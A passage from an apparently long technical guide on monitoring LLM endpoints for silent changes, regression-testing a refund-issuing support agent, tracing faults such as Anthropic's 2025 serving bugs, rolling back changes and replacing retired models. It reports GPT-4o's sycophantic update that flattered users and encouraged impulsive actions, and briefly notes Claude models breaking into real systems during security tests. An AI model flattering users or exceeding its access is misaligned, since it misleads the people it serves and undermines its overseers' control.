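| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

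This is a little less than one change per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on the paid versions of the same endpoints, so there were slightly fewer separate events.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but these models also made up most of the sample. OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for only about a quarter of the observation time, and the other hosts mostly serve open models. The differences between hosts are more informative. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year and Nebius had 0.9, although both serve open models.

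The result for OpenAI is evidence only against large changes. The invented example above, with an *S* of 0.125, would have been far too small to trigger the alarm. The rule would also miss a slow drift, because it compares each day with the day before rather than with a fixed baseline. The field study therefore used a much less sensitive version of the method than TinyChange did, and nobody knows how many smaller changes it missed.

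No one knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, either. The researchers had no record of what the providers had done, so they wrote to some of them in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a cosmetic change to the tokenizer.

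*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 it flagged a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, but the model itself may not have changed.

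### Alarms without harm

None of these methods can distinguish a new model from new hardware, so finding the cause of a change takes separate work. They also can't measure harm. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints, the distance between them explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores on programming tasks differed.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own endpoint by sending 12 prompts 50 times each. Responses from all six hosts differed significantly from the official endpoint's, while a second sample from the official endpoint did not differ significantly from the first. The size of the difference had little detectable relation to the hosts' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

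Long tasks may be more vulnerable, because an agent that makes many calls has more chances to get a bad one. Wu and colleagues also looked for occasional large deviations in long answers, which an average can hide, and found the largest at the host DigitalOcean. Its pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, was 82.6% for the quarter of tasks with the least model output and 13.6% for the quarter with the most. However, longer tasks are usually harder for any model, and the gap between hosts didn't grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues treat the link as a possibility to investigate. That possibility is a reason for the ticket agent's owner to include some long tickets in the tests that follow an alarm.

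Changes to the test's own settings can also cause alarms. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its configuration. Even small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, often set off the alarm for some models. The owner would want to know if the provider made such a change. But an alarm caused by a colleague editing the test program isn't evidence that the endpoint changed, so the owner should pin the program and its settings.

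Some endpoints vary so much that alarms become useless. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' service raised an alarm at nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra, but none on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. An owner who needs steady behavior could reasonably choose a host on that basis.

### Changes that the checks miss

The prompt "x" exercises very little of what the ticket agent uses, because it involves no tools, long conversation or angry customer. Even a much stricter safety classifier would probably not change the answer. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also shorten replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token.

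Faults that affect only some requests are also easy to miss. Chauvin and colleagues report that faults in Anthropic's serving systems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak in 2025. If a fault affects that share of requests at random, there is a 59% chance that three test requests will all miss it. About 40 of 250 requests would hit it, but the test would detect it only if the fault changed the answers to those prompts.

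A dishonest provider could also recognize the test and treat it differently. It could send "x" to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one, or store old answers and repeat them. Wu and colleagues note that any published list of prompts is open to this trick. Keeping the list secret only delays the problem, because the provider sees every prompt when it arrives. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial resellers of well-known models, uses model equality testing as one of its checks but warns that passing it doesn't certify that a reseller serves the right model.

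A large provider that sells its own model probably has little to gain from such deception and a reputation to lose. A reseller has a stronger incentive because it can charge for an expensive model and save money by serving a cheap one. An owner who has to use a reseller can make tests harder to recognize by sending them from the agent's usual account at irregular times and by including old tickets with the customers' details replaced. This makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out.

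### From a cheap alarm to a full test

The owner can use the lightweight check to decide when to run the full regression test. When a change is unannounced, unlike a planned update, the old version may no longer exist by the time the check raises an alarm. In that case, the owner has only stored results for comparison. Each time the agent passes the full regression test, the owner should therefore save the results and record a new baseline for the endpoint on the same day.

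If the ticket agent's model doesn't return log probabilities or accept a low temperature, a schedule could look like this:

| When | What the owner runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent passes a full test | 1,000 answers to each of five choice prompts, stored as the baseline | Up to $1 |
| Every day | 50 new answers to each prompt, compared with the baseline | Up to 5 cents |
| At the first alarm | The same check again with fresh answers | Up to 5 cents |
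| If the second check agrees | The sequential test on refund tasks | Usually under $15 |
| Immediately afterward | All 200 tasks, five times each | $150 |
| Every month without an alarm | All 200 tasks, once | $30 |

Repeating the check reduces the number of false alarms the owner acts on. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 a year on an unchanged endpoint. If the owner acts only when a second test also detects a change, that falls to about one. The true number will be somewhat higher because both tests use the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline can cause a false alarm in both.

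Leshin and colleagues use a cumulative rule, which adds up evidence from successive checks until the total passes a limit. In their trials with a locally hosted model, it detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. At one check a day, the ticket agent could have run for more than two weeks under the new setting. The owner could use both rules, the quick one for large changes and the cumulative one for small changes.

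If the endpoint returns log probabilities, tracking them hourly can replace the daily check and would detect changes sooner. If it doesn't but allows a low temperature, border inputs are the next choice. The owner may have to search for new ones after each real change, though, because an update can break the old ties, as Leshin and colleagues point out. A fixed set of ordinary prompts doesn't have this problem.

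While the tests run after a second alarm, the owner should lower the limit on automatic refunds or have staff handle them. If the agent passes, the changed endpoint becomes the new baseline. If it fails, staff handle refunds until someone has found the cause.

The monthly test is necessary because the daily check can miss changes that matter. One pass through 200 tasks can detect a fall of about 10 points in the pass rate, but not a much smaller one. The owner can also watch figures from live work, such as the share of tickets that end in a refund, a refusal or a transfer to staff. These figures cover everything the agent does, including tool calls that no endpoint check touches. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a search for the unknown moment when a series of measurements changes pattern. The paper notes that the cause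 may lie in the users' requests, the tools or the refusal policy as well as in the model. Refunds might also jump because a billing error charged hundreds of customers twice, and the owner has to rule out ordinary explanations like this before blaming an update.

Before starting any of this, the owner should check that the provider's terms allow automated testing, since some contracts restrict benchmarking.

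## Tracing a change to its cause and undoing it

Regression tests and endpoint checks can show that the ticket agent's behavior has changed, but not why. The owner still has to find the cause, restore whatever worked before, and repair the damage the agent did in the meantime.

Suppose the owner releases a new model snapshot and a new version of the refund package on a Friday, after they pass the regression test together. On Saturday the payment company updates its tool server without changing any tool description. On Monday, staff find that customers who paid twice for one item have got back everything on the invoice. The owner can investigate in six steps:

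1. Limit the agent's permissions. Switch off refunds or have a person approve each one, and cancel any calls that are already waiting. The agent can keep its read-only tools and draft replies for staff.
2. Save the logs, tool lists, instructions and settings before changing anything, and suspend the automatic deletion of old logs.
3. Replay a fixed set of tickets in a test environment with the agent as it is now. Include tickets that went well along with those that went wrong. If nothing fails, the replay may lack a condition that matters, such as an hour's wait for approval.
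4. Replay the same tickets with the old model, tools and instructions. If the agent still fails, none of the three known updates explains the problem, and the owner should look for a change elsewhere, for example in the agent program.
5. Restore one part at a time, leaving the other two at their new versions.
6. Test the remaining combinations.

If the old configuration passes step 4, the owner can put it back into service and finish the investigation in the test environment. This assumes the payment company also publishes its server as a package, so the owner can run either release. Otherwise the owner needs a stand-in server that returns the old description and imitates the old tool. The stand-in will be only as accurate as the owner's knowledge of how that tool worked.

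### One part at a time or all eight combinations

Three parts with two versions each make eight configurations. In this invented case, they perform as follows:

| Model | Tools | Instructions | Refund tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 90% |
| New | Old | Old | 90% |
| Old | New | Old | 90% |
| Old | Old | New | 90% |
| New | Old | New | 90% |
| Old | New | New | 90% |
| New | New | Old | 70% |
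| New | New | New | 70% |

The old model always included the amount in a refund call, but the new model leaves it out. This did no harm with the old tool, which refunded only the charge named in the call when the amount was missing. The new tool refunds the whole invoice in that case. The agent fails only when both updates are present, so Friday's regression test could not have caught the problem.

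The pass rate would recover whether the owner restored the model or the tools first, so they would blame the model provider in the first case and the payment company in the second. Adding each update separately to the old agent would be even more misleading, because all three versions would pass. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) calls this *interference*, where each change works on its own but the combination fails.

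*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and agent programs on medical tasks, gives a way to measure such an interaction:

$$\gamma = \bar{y} - (\mu + \alpha + \beta)$$

Here *ȳ* is the average score of one pair, *μ* is the average over all pairs, and *α* and *β* are how far each member of the pair moves the score from that average. In the example, *μ* is 85%, and the new model and the new tools each lower the score by 5 points. If their effects added up, the pair would score 75%. It scores 70%, so the interaction is −5 points.

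By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 214 runs of each version. Restoring one part at a time involves five configurations: the old agent, the new agent and three that each have one part restored.

| Plan | Configurations | Runs of each | Total runs | Cost at 15 cents a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part at a time | 5 | 214 | 1,070 | $161 |
| All eight, comparing averages | 8 | 54 | 432 | $65 |
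| All eight, comparing individual configurations | 8 | 214 | 1,712 | $257 |

Testing all eight configurations can take fewer runs because each run helps compare the old and new versions of the model, the tools and the instructions. Four configurations use the old model and four use the new one, so running each configuration 54 times gives 216 runs with each model. In the example, the pass rate averages 90% with the old model and 80% with the new one, and the gap between the old and new tools is the same. The pass rate averages 85% with either set of instructions, so the owner can rule out the instruction change.

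Averages can hide a fault that requires all three updates. If only the all-new agent fell from 90% to 80%, the average for the new model would drop by 2.5 points, too little for 432 runs to detect reliably, and the owner would need the most expensive plan. A 20-point drop, like the one in the example, takes only 64 runs per configuration to detect, or 320 runs to restore one part at a time. It makes sense to restore one part at a time first, since this may produce a repair the same day, and then run the other three configurations before blaming anyone.

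*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) used the same eight-way design to find out which of three tools helped an agent translate mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Interactions also appear in comparisons of finished products. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that adding one search helper to an otherwise identical agent program reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming benchmark. Much of their evidence comes from public leaderboards and companies' own reports, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often an update causes one.

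The place where an error appears can also be misleading about its cause. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined bug reports in which a model's output didn't fit what the agent program was written to handle. In one, the model called a valid tool but left out a required value. The same kind of mistake produced different symptoms depending on which layer of the program caught it. An error message from the refund tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool caused the error.

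### Updates that contain many changes

Eight configurations are manageable, but ten changes would make 1,024. Zeller's method, *delta debugging*, avoids testing them all by dividing the changes into halves. If one half causes the failure alone, the search continues there. If neither does, the cause is a combination, and the method searches each half with the other half applied. In Zeller's examples with eight changes, it finds one faulty change in five tests and a faulty pair in seven. When a new version of another program, with 178,000 changed lines, broke Zeller's own software, a prototype found the single change responsible within a few hours.

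The ticket agent's owner could use this method if the new refund package had eight edited sentences. But Zeller's method relies on each test being right, and an agent's results vary from run to run. If each of five tests is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time, and one wrong result can send the search into the wrong half. Each test therefore has to be a batch of runs, and the owner should confirm the result by removing the suspected sentence and testing again. Some combinations may not work, such as when the old instructions refer to a tool that the new server has dropped. Zeller counts such a test as unresolved because it gives no evidence about the original failure.

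Making changes separately takes less work than untangling them later. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a regression that couldn't be attributed to any one change because a prompt had been revised in three ways at once. The researchers made two more versions of the prompt, each with a single change. The third change needed no test because it told the model what to do when its toolbox was empty, and the agent program never left it empty. Reading the code before testing can save an owner hundreds of runs.

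Bundling changes together can also cause a team to reject a good repair. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), an automated search for better agent programs combined bug fixes with new prompt text about cleaning up. The new text led the agent to delete things it still needed, and its score fell. With the bug fixes alone, the agent scored 63.3%, only 1.1 points below its starting score and much better than the bundled versions.

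### When the old model is no longer available

If the provider has retired the old snapshot, the owner can still vary the tools and instructions across the four configurations that use the new model. Running each configuration 107 times gives 214 runs with the old tools and 214 with the new ones, and the same split for the instructions. In the example, the agent would pass 90% of tasks with the old tools and 70% with the new ones. The owner would blame the payment company and never learn that the failures also depended on the new model's tendency to leave out the amount. Going back to the old tool or making the agent program reject refund calls with no amount would still fix the problem.

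If all four configurations fail, the model is the most likely cause. The owner can compare the failures with saved results from the old model's last regression test if the tasks and the rest of the setup are the same. Another snapshot from the same generation can be tested in place of the old model, but a pass shows only that the substitute works.

If the provider changes the software behind a pinned snapshot without announcing it, the owner also has no old version to call. Replaying the tickets on another host of the same model can help find the cause. If the agent fails only on the provider's own endpoint, the cause is probably in that endpoint's serving systems or filters. If it fails on both, the hosts may share the fault, or the cause may be in the agent.

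### What the owner must already have logged

None of this works unless the owner has kept the right records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need to explain or reconstruct an incident. For the ticket agent, the records would include:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Full input and output of every model call, including system prompt and tool descriptions | Replaying a ticket |
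| Model identifier, host, settings, time and the provider's request number | Grouping tickets by version; asking the provider about one |
| Hashes or versions of the instructions, agent program and tool descriptions, with stored copies | Rebuilding the old agent |
| Every tool call, its result and the number of any refund, message or repository it created | Finding and reversing actions |
| The customer's record before and after the agent changed it | Restoring old values |
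| A dated list of updates, including suppliers' notices | Matching a change in behavior to its possible causes |
| Results of the last regression test that the agent passed | Comparing versions after the old model is gone |

Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping any reasoning text the model produces. This text may reveal a false assumption, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

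Full logs contain customers' private details, so the owner has to limit access to them and eventually delete them. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that investigators can extend, and a longer one for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. The owner can't rely on the provider's copy instead. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider stored nothing.

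Keeping logs for 30 days may not be enough. One of the Claude faults of 2025 began on 5 August, and Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September. By then, an owner who deleted logs after 30 days would have lost the records of the first 13 days of affected tickets.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude's serving systems

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the systems that serve the models, and says that the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic served Claude on Amazon Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and offered it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

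| Fault | Period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; main fix 4 September, last platforms repaired by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August |
| Compiler fault in token selection | From 25 August; withdrawn 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

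The routing fault sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of one million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The share peaked at only 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

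A configuration error on TPU servers caused the corrupted output. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The compiler fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Each model is spread over many chips, so before choosing a token, the software has to find the highest-scoring candidates across all of them. The model computed the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Scores of 2.001 and 2.003 both round to 2 in the 16-bit format, but at 32 bits the second is higher. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token from the candidates.

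In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for missing tokens. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate method the software used to find the top candidates quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

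### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw none, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. When faults overlap, an engineer who fixes one may still see bad answers and conclude that the fix failed. Zeller recommends undoing each cause once it is found, then repeating the search.

The routing was "sticky": after one request went to the wrong server, later messages in that conversation probably went there too. If each request had been misrouted independently at the 0.8% rate, about 8% of ten-message conversations would have had at least one answer from the wrong server. If every follow-up stayed on the same server, only 0.8% of conversations would have been affected, but all ten of their answers would have come from the wrong server. A few people had a very bad experience, while the average hardly changed.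 Asking again in the same conversation would probably not have helped them.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault would have been hard to detect early on, when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If a model passes 90% of one-request tasks and every misrouted request fails, the pass rate would fall by only 0.7 points. Detecting that drop with the error rates used above would take about 31,000 runs before the change and 31,000 after. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 113 runs of each would be enough.

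The compiler fault was also inconsistent. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations had run before it or whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules prevented engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. A dated list of changes next to the complaint figures might have made the connection easier to see.

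Anthropic's notices were incomplete at first. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 9 September that the company had found and resolved two faults, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The page added Opus 3 on 12 September, the day Anthropic withdrew the faulty code for that model. An owner whose agent used Opus 3 had to replay old tickets to know whether the problem was over. Replaying them on Bedrock would also have given a useful comparison, since the corrupted output and the compiler fault didn't affect other companies' platforms.

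Anthropic fixed the routing and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed. It also added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones. It promised continuous quality checks on the live systems and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who found no sign of ordinary unit tests for the compiler fault and thought the company was relying too heavily on evaluations. His objection seems fair for a fault in one small routine, whose output can be compared with an exact answer. Neither unit tests nor evaluations would necessarily catch problems in another layer, such as those in Claude Code the following spring.

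### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A team can undo an update before it knows what caused the behavior change, as OpenAI did in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

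The automated tests generally looked good, including those for behavior. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

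The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, working gradually to keep the service stable, and the process took about 24 hours. The ticket agent's owner could add an instruction to state every refund amount as a similar stopgap. That would be another change, so the owner should log it and leave it out of the replays.

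OpenAI's explanation of the cause changed slightly between its two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the other, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The combined changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Confirming it would require training models with different combinations of the changes, which costs far more than running eight versions of a ticket agent.

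OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a release even when the numbers look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update properly because it expected the effect to be subtle. The equivalent for the ticket agent is to let an experienced support worker delay an update that passes every test but produces replies that seem wrong.

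### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the old version of an agent stops further errors but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which the program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which may be impossible to reverse.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, the person making the repair must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. A wrong category on a support ticket usually meets all three. A refund fails the second condition because getting the money back may require the customer or a bank to cooperate. An email to a customer fails the third, and so does making a repository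 public. The owner can make the repository private again, but someone may already have copied a crash log with customers' details.

Restoring a backup can erase valid changes made since it was saved. Suppose the agent wrote a wrong address into a customer's record on Saturday, and the customer updated her phone number on Sunday. Restoring Friday's record would correct the address but erase the new number. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with small text files, restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later edits. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for a person to settle. The owner should restore only the fields the agent changed, and only if nobody has changed them since.

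If exact restoration is impossible, the owner can *compensate*, for example by sending a correction. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare for this. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and carries these out in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the agent's actions so that it can undo the latest ones first. Both need a record of what each action changed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems could reverse effects outside the agent, and that a system can't reverse them later unless it recorded the necessary references when it acted. For the ticket agent, the reference could be the refund's number, stored with the ticket.

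### Finding the affected tickets

The search starts with every ticket the agent handled from when the update arrived until the owner limited the agent's permissions, including work already in progress when the update arrived. The owner should use the logged versions, not the announced dates, to identify these tickets, because a gradual release can reach some requests earlier than others.

A quick automated search can then pick out likely cases for closer review. Anthropic did this in 2026 after Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It first scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Checking that a search finds the known cases is a useful minimum test.

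In the refund example, the program can list every refund call without an amount and every refund larger than the duplicate charge. Some faults leave no such sign. In the Claude case, an owner could have searched English replies for Thai characters, but nothing in a reply showed that it came from the wrong server. Wrongly refused refunds are also easy to miss because they leave no refund record. The owner can look for complaints and reopened tickets, or rerun old tickets through the repaired agent in the test environment and compare the results.

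The owner should also have someone read a random sample of the tickets that the search didn't flag. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the owner can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged tickets are wrong. With 10,000 unflagged tickets, that could still leave almost 100 errors, so the owner should check a larger sample for refunds and disclosures of private data than for ticket summaries. If other programs used a faulty summary, for instance to decide who gets a discount, the owner has to trace and correct those decisions too.

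## Replacing a model before it is retired

Pinning keeps the ticket agent's model unchanged only while the provider serves that snapshot. The provider stops serving it on its *retirement* date, and the agent needs another model by then. Announcing that date in advance is called *deprecation*. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in its snapshot's name, and retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 14 months after the date in its own. An owner who pins a model like these should expect to replace it about once a year.

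### Notice periods and late requests

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and the last six announcements gave 60 to 62 days. OpenAI promises longer notice that varies by type of model. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sets its own periods for the models it serves through Bedrock. Google's notice has varied widely in the past year. The latest Google cases come from the company's release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

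| Service | Notice | Recent case | What happens to late requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized and image models, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | The model no longer accepts them |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 | Error 404 |
| Google's Gemini API | 103 days for Gemini 2.0, 29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 for Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 | Often another model answers |
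| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for the rest | Claude 3 Haiku: ended 10 September 2026 in most regions | An error |

OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but may shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and gives no reason on its deprecation page.

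OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a deprecated model. OpenAI's list of models also has an optional `shutdown_date` field that a program can read. The owner could check it every day and open a ticket as soon as a date appears.

A model's retirement is easy to notice if requests to it return an error. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of that automation service that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail when they ran. With automatic redirection, the agent keeps working, but on a model its owner may never have tested. Google had used `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example of a stable name for production. Since 8 October 2026, less than five months after Gemini 3.5 Flash was released, requests to that name have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's release notes list the deprecation and the redirection on the same day, with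 no earlier warning.

Redirected requests can also fail. Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which checks tool calls differently, uses a different setting for reasoning and no longer accepts sampling parameters. Six weeks before deprecating Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice.

For an agent that issues refunds, an error is safer than a substituted model. If the provider reports the substitution, the agent program can get much the same effect by rejecting tool calls from any model except the approved one.

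### Different dates at different hosts

Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026. Bedrock served it until 10 September, 143 days longer by Abraham and Bucknall's count. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives later dates for some regions, with 13 November for five, including Seoul and Mumbai, and 27 November for Canada. Abraham and Bucknall found a longer gap for a Cohere model, which Bedrock kept for eleven months after Cohere retired it.

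A platform can also drop a model before the model's developer does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, 25 days' notice that the model would be removed on 1 June, seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date. Retirement dates can also differ between Google's two services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why one listed 20 October 2026 and the other had announced no date. The services may also handle requests for a retired model differently, since Google Cloud typically returns a 404 error.

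Moving to a host that retires the model later can give the owner more time to replace it, but the owner has to arrange the move early. According to AWS, new customers can't start using a model on Bedrock once it is in its notice period. The agent also has to pass its tests on the new host.

### Why providers retire models, and what users lose

Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. A model in service takes up processors even if few customers still use it. OpenAI's email about its 2026 shutdowns, reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, gives better reliability and a simpler choice of models as reasons.

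Customers lose behavior they built around when a model is replaced. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI accepted that any new model will do worse on some prompts, especially those developers tuned to the old model's quirks. Sanders didn't want to make developers swap models every few months. In *Request for GPT‑4.1 Access*, a programmer complained that GPT-5 often took several minutes to answer and wandered off topic. Another user argued in *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT* that an upgrade should keep the old assistant's behavior and add to it. Both are individual complaints without measurements, but they describe the kind of regression a release gate is supposed to catch.

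The strongest objections came from ChatGPT users. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from each consumer ChatGPT account as soon as that account got the new model. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. After users protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever deprecated it.

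On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had gained some of its warmth. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean 100,000 people. Some of them felt that GPT-5.2 lacked GPT-4o's understanding and blamed the newer model's additional guardrails. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI.

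None of this removed GPT-4o from the API. The February 2026 end date that VentureBeat reported for API access applied only to the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`. Two dated snapshots remain available until 14 January 2027, so a ticket agent pinned to either could keep using it until then, 17 months after GPT-4o first disappeared from ChatGPT. Developers who moved from the alias to the recommended replacement, `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, soon had to move again because OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for 23 July.

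Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term. It acknowledges that retiring a model takes it away from users who value it and researchers who need it for comparison, and carries risks for safety and for the model's own welfare. It hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until then developers have no access to them, and they have no date for a model's return and no right to have an old ticket replayed, so the ticket agent's owner has to plan as if the model will never return.

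### Moving the agent to its successor

The owner can't keep the old model past its retirement date, even if the successor fails the release gate, so the work has to start early enough to try a second candidate:

1. Find every use of the old model. Anthropic's console exports usage by model and API key, which can reveal a forgotten script or a test grader.
2. Run the full regression suite on the old model one last time and save the results, including complete transcripts. After retirement nobody can produce them again.
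3. Run the successor with the old instructions and compare it with the release gate's limits.
4. Adapt the instructions and settings, then repeat the whole suite.
5. Run the successor beside the old model on live tickets without letting it act.
6. Give it a small share of real tickets and increase the share in stages.
7. Keep a tested fallback after the old model has gone.

The provider's recommended replacement is only a candidate. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with a model from its Flash series. Neither company has tested its replacement on this owner's refund tickets. Recommendations also change. For example, Make told its users to move from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's page now recommends Sonnet 5.5.

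Settings that protected the agent on the old model can break it on the new one. An owner who had set a temperature for Claude Opus 4.5 would get errors from its recommended successor, Opus 5.5, until someone removed the setting. OpenAI offers a skill that its coding agent can use to migrate a project automatically. The migrated project may be a good first draft, but it needs the same review as any other change to the agent.

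Owners need more time to replace a model they have trained further, or fine-tuned. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of it. After 6 January 2027, even active customers can't start new training jobs on its self-serve platform. An owner who relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 may have to get the same behavior from written instructions or move to another provider.

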